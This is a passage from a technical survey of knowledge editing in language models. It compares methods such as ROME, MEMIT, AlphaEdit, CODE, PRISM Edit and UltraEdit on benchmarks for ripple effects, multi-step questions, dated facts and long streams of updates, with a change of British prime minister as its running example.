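In the example, suppose (1, 0) is the protected key. Then P is [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and, without the size penalty, the change becomes [[0, 0.5], [0, −1]]. The edited key still gets its new value and (1, 0) keeps its old one. But the output for (0.8, −0.6), which ROME left unchanged, moves by (−0.3, 0.6). Protection covers only the chosen keys, and it restricts which edits are possible. If (0, 1) were protected as well, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. For the same reason, a developer should keep facts that are due for an update out of the protected sample.

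In practice the protection is approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat any below 0.01 as zero. They tested 2,000 successive edits to CounterFact facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Long sequences of edits can make a model collapse, which matters most to anyone with thousands of facts to update.

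### Learned editors and side memories

Other methods train a second network to do the editing. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, which shows how to adjust each weight to make the new answer more probable. A small network, trained on sample edits, converts this gradient into a more targeted change. The gradient for a single example is a rank-one matrix, so the network can work with two vectors instead of a full matrix. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), MEND gets worse as edits move the model away from the weights MEND was trained with.

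Side memories leave the original weights unchanged. According to *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GRACE stores edits separately and changes a hidden state only when it lies within a set distance of a stored edit. WISE keeps edits in a side memory divided into sections, which it later merges, and uses this memory when a question seems to need it. The version of WISE that Hossain and Kagal tested did not apply its edits during generation, so the model's written answers stayed the same. As with a separately stored LoRA update, deleting a side memory brings the outdated fact back.

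### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

Meng and colleagues had some evidence that tracing finds the right place to edit. Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL carried over best to rephrasings when made around layer 18, close to where the traced effects peaked. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and tested how well the tracing results predicted whether the edits succeeded.

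The tracing results hardly predicted how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Tracing was only slightly more informative for erasing a fact than for replacing it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact could be stored in any of many layers, and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit may leave the old fact where it was.

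A successful edit at one location is also only weak evidence that the model stored the behaviour there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that editing just 16 attention heads made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did, but that truthfulness was not localised in those heads. The experiment tested a general behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about single facts.

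More recent work finds that tracing is better than guessing but often misses the best layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested every layer of three models to find the single layer that worked best across a whole dataset. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, editing GPT-2 XL at the traced layer scored 0.69 for reproducing the new text, compared with 0.83 at the best layer. For the newer Gemma3-12B, the scores were 0.68 and 0.85. The gap was much smaller on CounterFact, where GPT-2 XL scored 0.94 at the traced layer and 0.99 at the best one.

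Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues use gradients to choose which one to edit. For each layer, they calculate one gradient for the old answer and one for the new, multiply the two entry by entry, and add up the results over a sample of edits. They then edit the layer with the highest total. This was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. However, on GPT-2 XL, the average gain over tracing across all their measures was only about 2%.

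Tracing can also give different results for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. In *Moir* (2026), the tracing peak for Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions, so a trace of the base model may not apply to the chat model built from it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores correlated strongly with editing success in one of them, LLaDA (0.98), but only weakly in another, Dream (0.33).

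Choosing the layers by making trial edits is safer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares eight candidate bands of layers in Gemma-2-2B by applying MEMIT to the same 1,000 facts in each. Datta and colleagues found that a layer chosen on 10% of a dataset usually did nearly as well on the rest as the best layer, so the trial can be small.

An edit may not change the fact it targets, wherever in the weights it is made. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) edited models with statements of the form "X is Y" or "X is not Y", and the models tended to answer "Y" in both cases. The paper suggests that edits may often exploit a shortcut to the target word instead of changing the fact encoded in the model. If so, editing a model with "the prime minister is not Keir Starmer" could make it more likely to answer "Keir Starmer".

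### Does the new answer survive free generation?

A model in use has to write the new answer itself and then stop. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that most early tests of editing did not require this. They edited models one question at a time, using questions the models had originally got wrong, and scored the results in two ways. One was the usual method in editing research. In the other, the model received a task instruction with the question and wrote its answer freely, and another language model judged whether the answer was correct.

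| Method, on Llama-2-7b-chat | Usual scoring | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME (corrected version) | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The ranking also changed. Plain fine-tuning did better than every specialised editor on this model, although ROME did better than fine-tuning on Llama-3-8b (69.1% against 56.0%).

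Part of the difference comes from a practice called teacher forcing. To test for "Andy Burnham", the evaluator supplies the correct first token, "Andy", and checks whether the model continues with "Burnham". A model that would have started with "Keir" can still score half. The usual scoring also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, so anything the model writes afterwards doesn't count.

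Yang and colleagues varied these choices separately on Llama-3-8b. For ROME, cutting off the answer affected the score far more than teacher forcing did. With a plain question, replacing teacher forcing with free writing lowered the score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the answer run to its natural end lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%, with a language model as judge in both cases. Edited models often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another wrote "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

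Some of these failures therefore occur because the model keeps generating text after it has answered. A developer could reduce them by cutting off repetition or limiting the length of answers, but that would not help when the extra text contradicts the new fact or when the model never gives the new fact. With a task instruction and answers still cut to the right length, ROME scored 78.3%, so about a fifth of its edits failed even without extra text.

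## Making the new answer hold while keeping the old one as history

An edit can be flawed even if the model answers "Andy Burnham" when asked who the British prime minister is. The model may still give wrong answers to questions that depend on who holds the office, or it may name Burnham and then correct itself to Starmer a sentence later. The edit may also apply too broadly, so that the model names Burnham as the prime minister of 2025, when Starmer held the office.

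### Facts that depend on the edited one

When the prime minister changes, other facts change too, such as who is married to the prime minister and which office Burnham holds. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test question, all within two steps of the edited fact, and five of them apply to the premiership.

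| Kind of question | Example after the edit | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which office does Andy Burnham hold? | Prime minister |
| Composition, starting from the edited fact | Who is married to the British prime minister? | Marie-France van Heel |
| Composition, ending at the edited fact | Who heads the government of the country where Big Ben stands? | Andy Burnham |
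| Subject aliasing | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Andy Burnham |
| Relation specificity | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London |

The sixth, preservation, applies to relations that can have several objects. If an edit gives someone a new sibling, the model should still name the siblings it named before.

RippleEdits contains 4,000 edits, half of them real facts that had recently entered Wikidata and half invented. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only test questions for which the model already had the other facts it needed. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical generalisation was much harder for well-known subjects such as the United Kingdom, which have more facts connected to them. With ROME on GPT-J, its accuracy was 53.8% for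 randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

Dependent facts stay old in only some of the failures. Cohen and colleagues read samples of 200 failed answers for each of three models. After ROME edits, the models gave the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of them. In the others, they gave a different wrong answer or wrote something like "unknown". A developer who searches the answers for Starmer's family and career would therefore miss most of the failures.

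Cohen and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA.

### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier handover of the same office as its example. After the prime minister is edited from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, answering "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" requires two facts, the new prime minister and that person's spouse. The dataset's questions take two to four such steps. One part, MQuAKE-CF, uses invented changes, and the other, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes between Wikidata snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023.

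Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall each fact separately, and counted a case as correct if the model answered any of three wordings of the question correctly. Results on MQuAKE-T were still very poor.

| GPT-J on MQuAKE-T | Edited fact recalled | Multi-step question correct | Same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (old answers) | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
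| MEND | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 100% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Written reasoning probably helps because the model first writes that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak, so the second step becomes an ordinary question about Sunak. Without written reasoning, the model has to combine the two facts internally.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question separately, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed. It also distinguishes questions where the edited fact comes first from those where it comes second. This design is worth copying when testing an edit on questions that depend on it.

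Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a list outside the model. The model splits the question into steps, answers each one provisionally, and checks that answer against the closest entry in the list. When the list held only the edit for the case being tested, GPT-J got 85.9% of the MQuAKE-T cases right, but accuracy fell as the list grew.

MQuAKE-T is no longer a fair test of updating for recent models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* that two unedited models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, already gave the new answer to 52.3% and 60.8% of its two-step questions. The models' training text probably covers many of the changes. A developer can avoid this problem by using changes that happened after the model's training cutoff, and by running the questions on the unedited model first.

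### Deriving the test questions from rules

Zhong and colleagues chose the relations in MQuAKE by hand, which makes the benchmark hard to extend to a new subject area. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automate this work. They collect facts about the people and places in a set of questions from DBpedia, a public database, and run a program that looks for rules in those facts. One rule is that if X is married to Y and X is a citizen of Z, then Y has the nationality of Z. A language model then turns the rules and facts into questions. For example, if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the benchmark can include a question about her husband's nationality.

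Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large produced the largest gap between performance on edited facts and performance on the facts that follow from them. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 24.6 out of 100 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the facts that follow. Editing GPT-2 Medium with ROME gave scores of 16.4 and 8.7.

But these numbers are weak evidence. The models are all versions of GPT-2, and they did badly even on the edited facts. Another method, which adjusts individual neurons, scored 1.3 on edited facts and 14.3 on entailed ones. The model probably knew the entailed answers already, because an edit that mostly failed can't have spread to its consequences, though Moteu Ngoli and colleagues see the result as promising. The rules are also unreliable. Many married couples have different nationalities, and one published sample pairs a rule about thumbnail images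 with a question about Carl Sagan's occupation. Automatic rules could save a lot of work, but someone has to check that each one is true and that the answer depends on the edit.

*ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules for a different purpose, which is to update the dependent facts along with the edited one.

### Taking the new answer back

Li and colleagues studied a failure they call self-refutation, in which an edited model gives the new answer, then denies it and never returns to it. In one example, they edited Qwen-2.5-7B to replace Nicola Sturgeon with Humza Yousaf as head of the Scottish government. The model named Yousaf as the current head of government, added that he was not First Minister, and ended by answering "Nicola Sturgeon".

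To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues gave the edited model several prompts for each edit. Some were direct questions, while others offered the old and new answers as options and also asked the model to describe the subject, which makes the old associations more likely to surface. Another language model judged the responses. Li and colleagues counted an edit as self-refuting if even one response was self-refuting. The rate covers only edits for which the edited model gave the new answer to a direct question.

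On Llama-3.1-8B, with invented facts from MQuAKE-CF's two-step questions, the rate was 24.2% for MEMIT, 29.4% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. On direct questions alone, the rate ranged from 4.1% to 29.3% across the methods, so most users would see fewer contradictions than the combined figures suggest.

To test whether damage from the editing algorithm explained these results, Li and colleagues made unedited models begin each reply with "The answer is" and the new answer, then let them continue. Qwen-2.5-7B's continuation contradicted the new answer in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also contained a made-up news report about why the fact had changed, the rate fell to 6.6%.

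Li and colleagues conclude that overwriting a fact in isolation is inherently flawed. Their experiment supports a narrower claim.

The supplied answers were false, so an unedited model's denials of them were correct. For instance, after Li and colleagues made it name Austria as the actress Kelly McGillis's country of citizenship, its output stated that she is American. Real edits to the same model led to much less self-refutation (29.4% for MEMIT and 30.8% for AlphaEdit), so they must change more than the opening words. The news reports gave a reason for the change, but they also presented the new answer as current and the old one as obsolete. Testing a report that announced the change without explaining it would show how much the explanation contributes.

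### Training on the reason for a change

A news report in the prompt helps only while it is there. Li and colleagues' method, CODE, tries to train its effect into the weights:

1. A language model writes a short news article that announces the change and gives a reason for it, and a second model checks the article. For a real handover, ordinary news coverage could take its place.
2. The original model, with the article in its prompt, acts as the teacher and writes several reasoned answers. CODE keeps the one that makes the new answer most probable, per token, for the original model without the article.
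3. A copy of the model, the student, trains on this reasoning and answer through a LoRA update. It doesn't see the article.
4. The student writes its own answers. At each token, CODE compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's and adjusts the LoRA weights to bring them closer.

For a question q, an article N and a student answer y, the fourth step minimises

Σₜ KL( teacher(· | q, N, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ student(· | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

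Both models continue the same text, but only the teacher has the article. If the student starts to drift back to the old answer, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from that point. Llama's accuracy on two-step questions fell from 67.0% to 5.0% without this step, and to 12.0% without the third step.

| Two-step questions, invented facts | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: self-refuting | Qwen-2.5-7B: correct | Qwen-2.5-7B: self-refuting |
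|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.3% | 24.2% | 31.3% | 29.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 29.4% | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| CODE without the articles | 14.8% | 22.7% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| CODE | 67.0% | 6.5% | 75.3% | 5.8% |

The articles clearly matter, although this comparison doesn't separate the reason for the change from the rest of the text either.

For real changes, CODE's advantage in accuracy can be small. On MQuAKE-T's two-step questions, Llama scored 85.3% with CODE and 84.0% with AdaLoRA. The difference in self-refutation was larger, at 0.5% with CODE and 16.4% with AdaLoRA. CODE is also slow. A single edit took 569 seconds on one consumer graphics card, or 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90. Li and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

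They also didn't measure whether the old answer survives as history. One example hints that it might. After a CODE edit, Qwen generated an explanation that Sturgeon had resigned and that Yousaf had won the election to succeed her.

### Dating a fact instead of replacing it

*History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between correcting an error and updating a fact that used to be true. It argues that when a fact is updated, the model should keep the old answer and associate it with the period when it was true.

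The AToKe benchmark has 8,820 chains of successive facts with start and end years, such as the presidents of the United States. After an edit replaces one holder with the next, the model answers questions about both. GPT-J edited with ROME answered 99.99% of dated questions about the current holder correctly, but only 2.41% of those about the previous one. For MEMIT, the figures were 99.66% and 2.22%. After a series of edits to the same fact, accuracy on all the earlier holders was below 0.3%.

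Yin and colleagues' remedy, METO, works with any editing method. It prompts the model to find which holder it currently names, then edits in both that holder and the new one, each with its dates. It also edits the model to predict the dates, so that it completes "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". With METO, ROME's accuracy on previous holders rose to 20.25%, with almost no loss of accuracy on current ones. MEMIT's rose to 30.31%, but its accuracy on current holders fell to 86.4%. Both did even worse on questions that asked about "the previous president" without giving a year.

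AToKe is now mainly of historical interest, partly because its test cases are poor. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, counted a case as suitable for GPT-J if the model consistently recalled the old fact and consistently failed to recall the new one. Only 144 of 8,819 single-edit cases passed. Many of the low scores on history may therefore reflect facts that the model could never reliably recall. The cases also lacked variety, as 83% were about which team an athlete played for.

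### Years, months and days

AToKe dates its facts only by year, which is too coarse for many handovers. "Who was the British prime minister in 2026?" has two correct answers, while the same question about June 2026 has one. Zhao and colleagues built MTKE, a benchmark with 44 relations and dates given by day, month or year. After the same strict filter, it had 467 cases in which the old and new facts use the same unit of time and 362 in which they use different units.

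The SPIKE method calculates small additions to the model's hidden states at three places in a sentence: the start date, the end date and the subject. It stores these additions in a table under the subject, relation and dates. For each question, it looks for a matching entry. If it can't match the exact day, it tries the month and then the year, each time requiring a closer match on the relation. If it finds an entry, it applies the stored additions at layer 27 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Otherwise, the original model answers unaided.

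| Method, on GPT-J | Same unit: current | Same unit: past | Different units: current | Different units: past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME with METO | 91.2% | 19.1% | 92.3% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT with METO | 85.4% | 26.6% | 86.2% | 29.8% |
| SPIKE | 84.4% | 85.0% | 75.7% | 80.7% |

The jump in historical accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the filter kept only cases where the original model already gave the old fact correctly, and SPIKE passes unmatched questions to that same model. SPIKE mostly just has to avoid intervening on historical questions, and its 15% to 19% of errors show that it sometimes intervenes anyway. It is also a side memory, so the old answer remains in the model's weights.

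### One edit that gives two answers

In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) keep both answers in the weights instead. They first used causal tracing on 500 dated facts in Llama-3-8B, adding noise separately to the words for the subject and the words for the date. The model looked up the subject in layers 4 to 8, in much the same way regardless of the date. Information about the date travelled separately to the end of the prompt, where later layers used it to choose between answers.

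This is awkward for an editor that works at the subject's last token. Let k₁ and k₂ be the keys there for a question about 2025 and one about late 2026. A change Δ to the weight matrix moves the two outputs by Δk₁ and Δk₂, and these can differ by at most

‖Δk₁ − Δk₂‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ · ‖k₁ − k₂‖

If the date comes after the subject, the keys are identical and so are the two changes. If the date comes first, the keys can differ, but Huang and colleagues compared the hidden states in layers 4 to 8 and found them nearly the same (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). An edit at this point therefore has little room to store separate values for Starmer and Burnham.

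PRISM Edit stores a single value that the later layers can read in two ways. Like ROME, it searches for a vector to put in place of the model's own hidden state, but it tests each candidate on three prompts at once. One has a date after the handover and should lead to Burnham, one has an earlier date and should lead to Starmer, and one has no date and should lead to Burnham. The search minimises

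L(new date) + 2 L(old date) + 2 L(no date) + a penalty on side effects

where each L is the negative log-probability of the wanted answer. PRISM Edit then writes the vector into the feed-forward weights, as other locate-and-edit methods do.

Huang and colleagues collected 22,708 changes from Wikidata in which the new holder started in 2023 or later. They tested on 1,000 of these in batches of 100 and required the model to write the right name. They gave the other editing methods the old and new facts as separate edits.

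| Llama-3-8B, real changes | New date | Old date | Both dates right | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| METO | 30.5% | 39.7% | 13.1% | 20.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 19.4% | 34.1% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% | 61.7% |

PRISM Edit is by far the best of these, but it still got both dates right for little more than a third of the facts. The unedited model knew few of the old answers, so the edit taught it most of those counted in the 60.8% rather than preserving them. Results may differ for a fact like Starmer's premiership, which a model has seen in thousands of articles.

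Results on GPT-J also cast doubt on how strict the geometric limit is. Using two separate edits, AlphaEdit got both dates right for 95.3% of the same facts, close to PRISM Edit's 97.7%. The gap was larger on undated questions, where PRISM Edit scored 91.2% and AlphaEdit 48.0%. Most people don't put a date in their questions, so including an undated prompt in the search may be the most useful part of the method, and developers could try it with other editors.

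On Llama-3, GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights, got both dates right for 93.5% of the facts when the test used the same wording as the edit. On rephrased questions, it did no better than the unedited model.

Huang and colleagues tested PRISM Edit only with dates given by year and with one old and one new answer per fact. We therefore don't know whether it could distinguish between Sunak, Starmer and Burnham, or date the handover to the right day in July.

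### When to delete instead

Dating a fact makes sense only if it was once true. A false accusation against a private person was never true, and often there is no correct answer to replace it, so deletion is the better choice. Deletion is also better when someone has a right to have personal data erased, even if the data was once correct. A model that gives someone's home address from 2019 with the right date still discloses it.

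A withdrawn drug dose is a harder case, because doctors and courts may have good reasons to ask what the recommended dose was in 2019. But a model that keeps the old dose in its weights might also give it when asked an undated question, and even PRISM Edit failed to produce the new answer to 38.3% of undated questions on Llama-3. Not all of those failures would have been the old answer, but a single outdated dose could harm a patient. It is safer to delete the old dose from the weights and keep the superseded guideline, with its dates, in a document store that the model can search when someone asks about the past.

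## Keeping up with thousands of changes

Developers rarely need to update just one fact, because ministers, coaches and guidelines change every week. Each edit changes weights that earlier edits have already altered, and it can undo those edits. Small amounts of damage to unrelated knowledge also add up. If each edit spoils 0.1% of the unrelated answers that are still correct, only about 37% of the originally correct answers will remain correct after 1,000 edits.

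ROME and MEMIT put earlier edits at particular risk. Both methods protect old knowledge with the matrix C, which comes from ordinary Wikipedia text and doesn't include the keys of previously edited facts. Nothing in their formulas specifically protects those edits from later ones. AlphaEdit has a separate term for earlier edits, which is probably one reason it outlasted MEMIT.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

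Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested what happens over a much longer stream. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, comes from a program that anyone can rerun as Wikidata changes:

1. It compares two successive snapshots of Wikidata and separates the triples that stayed the same from those that are new or different.
2. It discards triples with very long names, names in non-Roman script, or several objects for the same subject and relation.
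3. It pairs each changed triple with a similar one that has a different object, to test locality.
4. It looks for changed triples that form a chain, such as (podcast, named after, iPod) and (iPod, manufacturer, Apple). About 3.9% of them can form one.
5. Language models turn the triples into questions, reword them, and reword them again in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.
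6. A last filter removes questions that give away the answer or lose the subject.

The first version has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches, covering February to July 2024. Thede and colleagues updated five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one batch after another. After each batch, they tested the models on the edited questions, the rewordings, the character versions, the locality questions and the two-step questions.

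Many of these changes come from volunteers filling gaps in Wikidata, not from facts going out of date. For example, the benchmark includes a question about who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, a medieval poet and mathematician, for which the model has no formerly correct answer to replace. The second step may also remove some real changes of office-holder, because Wikidata often keeps former office-holders beside the current one. WikiBigEdit is therefore a better test of absorbing many facts than of replacing old ones, and none of its five tests checks whether the model still knows the old answer as a historical fact.

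### Editors collapse and averaged LoRA holds up

ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its edits in a side memory, kept learning new facts for longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had gradually fallen back to that of the unedited model.

Ordinary LoRA training did better. Thede and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter for ten passes over each batch, and this worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates. Accuracy then fell, eventually to the starting level or below, particularly on the locality and two-step questions. Higher-rank adapters were unstable.

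Thede and colleagues prevented most of this decline by averaging the adapter's new weights with its previous ones after each batch, using an interpolation weight of 0.25. Averaging limits how far a single batch can move the weights, which presumably explains why this version learned more slowly at first. It overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 edits and forgot little. Training on later batches sometimes improved its answers about earlier ones.

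LoRA had an advantage over the editors, though, because it saw each batch ten times, while ROME makes each edit only once. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* how much the order of training can matter. Researchers who use fine-tuning as a baseline for editing usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then go on to the next. Yang and colleagues instead passed repeatedly over the whole list, as in normal training, and kept everything else the same. On 1,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, this raised the success rate of the fine-tuning method FT-M on Mistral-7B from 41.1% to 100%, and that of AdaLoRA on Llama-3-8B from 3.8% to 90.5%.

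Updating the weights on several facts at a time also did less damage to the model's general abilities than updating them on one. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains only one part of the network, usually the matrix W₂ in a late layer. It handled 100,000 edits, and in other tests it worked on a model with 72 billion parameters.

For a stream of updates, Yang and colleagues suggest adding each new fact to a cumulative list and fine-tuning on the whole list again, or collecting updates into small batches if they aren't urgent. Training on the whole list makes the problem easier because the model is trained on its earlier updates again. The developer can also remove entries that have become outdated. For example, when Burnham leaves office, the developer can replace his entry with his successor's before the next run.

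### Retrieval wins, except on two-step questions

Retrieval beat every other method in Thede and colleagues' comparison. They stored each new question with its answer, then added the two most similar entries to the prompt when answering a question. Accuracy on the edited questions was almost perfect because the store contained those exact questions. Accuracy was 78.64% on rewordings and 66.16% on the character versions, which are more informative results. Even with the whole benchmark in the store, answering took at most twice as long.

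Retrieval also has a form of forgetting. Accuracy on rewordings from earlier batches fell as the store grew, because more entries competed for the two places in the prompt.

Two-step questions hardly improved. For example, "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" doesn't mention the iPod, so a similarity search is unlikely to find the fact about Apple. The search retrieved both facts for only about 10% of these questions, and even then the models did only about as well as with the first fact alone. Splitting the question into steps, as Zhong and colleagues' MeLLo does, should help with the search, but MeLLo also became less accurate as its list grew.

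### When the store itself is out of date

The store in this experiment was unusually clean, since it held short entries with the new answer. A real store holds articles, many of which were correct when written but are now outdated. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles, with 96,124 questions whose answers had changed. The first five results included an outdated passage for 88.4% of the questions and a current one for 87.1%. Favouring recent documents reduced the outdated share to 49.5%, but also reduced the current share to 70.2%.

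The model then has to choose between the passages. Ouyang and colleagues gave each model the current date and the date of each passage, and told it to prefer the newest information.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-70B correct | Llama-3.1-8B correct | Qwen2.5-7B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and irrelevant | 93.2% | 90.3% | 79.8% |
| Current and outdated, newest first | 90.1% | 71.3% | 42.1% |
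| Current and outdated, oldest first | 75.1% | 63.7% | 70.0% |

The best order for the passages depends on the model. The Llama models did better with the newest passage first, but Qwen did far better with it last. A developer therefore has to test the order on each model they use.

An outdated document can also make a model wrong about something it already knows. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, each with an official source for the old and the new position. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without a document. Adding one outdated document made a Llama model get 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document, the figures were 66% and 75%. These samples were small, at about 50 questions per model.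 In a separate test of a stronger model, GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

Instructing a model to trust the retrieved text is a common way to stop it from using its own outdated knowledge, but the instruction also makes the model more likely to accept an outdated document.

Documents should be marked with the date their information stopped applying, as well as the date they were published. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 old recommendations and asked models about each one as of a date before it was withdrawn and a date after. Given only the dates, the models hardly changed their answers. When the prompt said when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. The models chose between two answers, which is easier than writing one,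 but adding an end date takes little work. For example, an archived article on Starmer's government should carry a note that he left office on 20 July 2026, as well as its publication date.

Ranking newer documents higher helped less. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but only slightly when they were missing. Wrong dates could make the results worse.

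### Editors built for long streams

Several newer editors are designed for long streams, and two of them have results on WikiBigEdit. UltraEdit, from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, computes each change in one step. For every edit, it records the key h that enters a weight matrix and the gradient at the matrix's output, which shows how that output should move to make the new answer more probable. It joins the two into one list of numbers, z, and rescales it:

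ẑ = (z − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry over all edits so far. UltraEdit updates them with every batch. The rescaled gradients, multiplied by a step size, give the wanted changes in output. If these are the columns of V and the original keys are the columns of H, the change to the matrix is

Δ = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + I)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix I in place of C. UltraEdit therefore needs neither a sample of old keys nor a search for the value that produces the new answer.

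Why the old knowledge survives is less obvious. Gu and colleagues argue that rescaling makes C roughly equal to the identity, but their formula uses the keys from before rescaling, so the argument doesn't quite fit. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain it more convincingly in *More Edits, More Stable*. Subtracting the mean removes the component that all edits share and leaves what is specific to each one. Successive changes to the weights are then nearly at right angles to each other, so they interfere less, and their size stays bounded. The estimates of μ and σ improve as more edits arrive, and Ma and colleagues found that edits worked better when others had come before them. Their proof assumes that the gradients drift less and less over time, which fits their measurements.

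When Ma and colleagues removed the rescaling, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the edited questions fell to 39.13%, almost exactly what it had been before any editing (39.14%). They describe this as a collapse, but the edits had only become too small to have an effect, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks.

The paper's own editor, StableEdit, adds a few practice edits at the start and extends the rescaling to account for correlations between entries. Both editors remained stable over 500,000 WikiBigEdit updates.

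| Accuracy on reworded questions | Before editing | UltraEdit | StableEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 29.1% | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.5% | 63.6% | 66.9% |

UltraEdit and StableEdit are also fast. At the measured 0.07 seconds per edit, UltraEdit would make 500,000 edits in about ten hours. StableEdit would take about fourteen hours, AlphaEdit 35 days, and Li and colleagues' CODE most of a year.

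These results are evidence against the claim that editors must collapse on long streams of real updates. Neither paper compares its editor with retrieval or averaged LoRA on WikiBigEdit, so the results don't show that editing beats these simpler methods. The 78.64% for retrieval comes from a different set of models and a different scoring procedure, so it isn't directly comparable with the table.

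The usual scoring is also generous. When Gu and colleagues had another language model judge the answers on ZsRE instead, UltraEdit's success rate fell from 90.1% to 52.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 85.3% to 24.5% on Mistral-7B. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found a similar gap for single edits. Gu and colleagues ran this check only on ZsRE because of its cost, so the WikiBigEdit figures may also drop with a model as judge.

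Other large editing tests in this literature aren't built from real changes. UltraEdit's longest run, of 2 million edits, used ordinary Wikidata facts, whether or not they had changed. *HiEdit* (2026) reports its main results on 8,000 successive edits from ZsRE and CounterFact.

### Training on news that never happened

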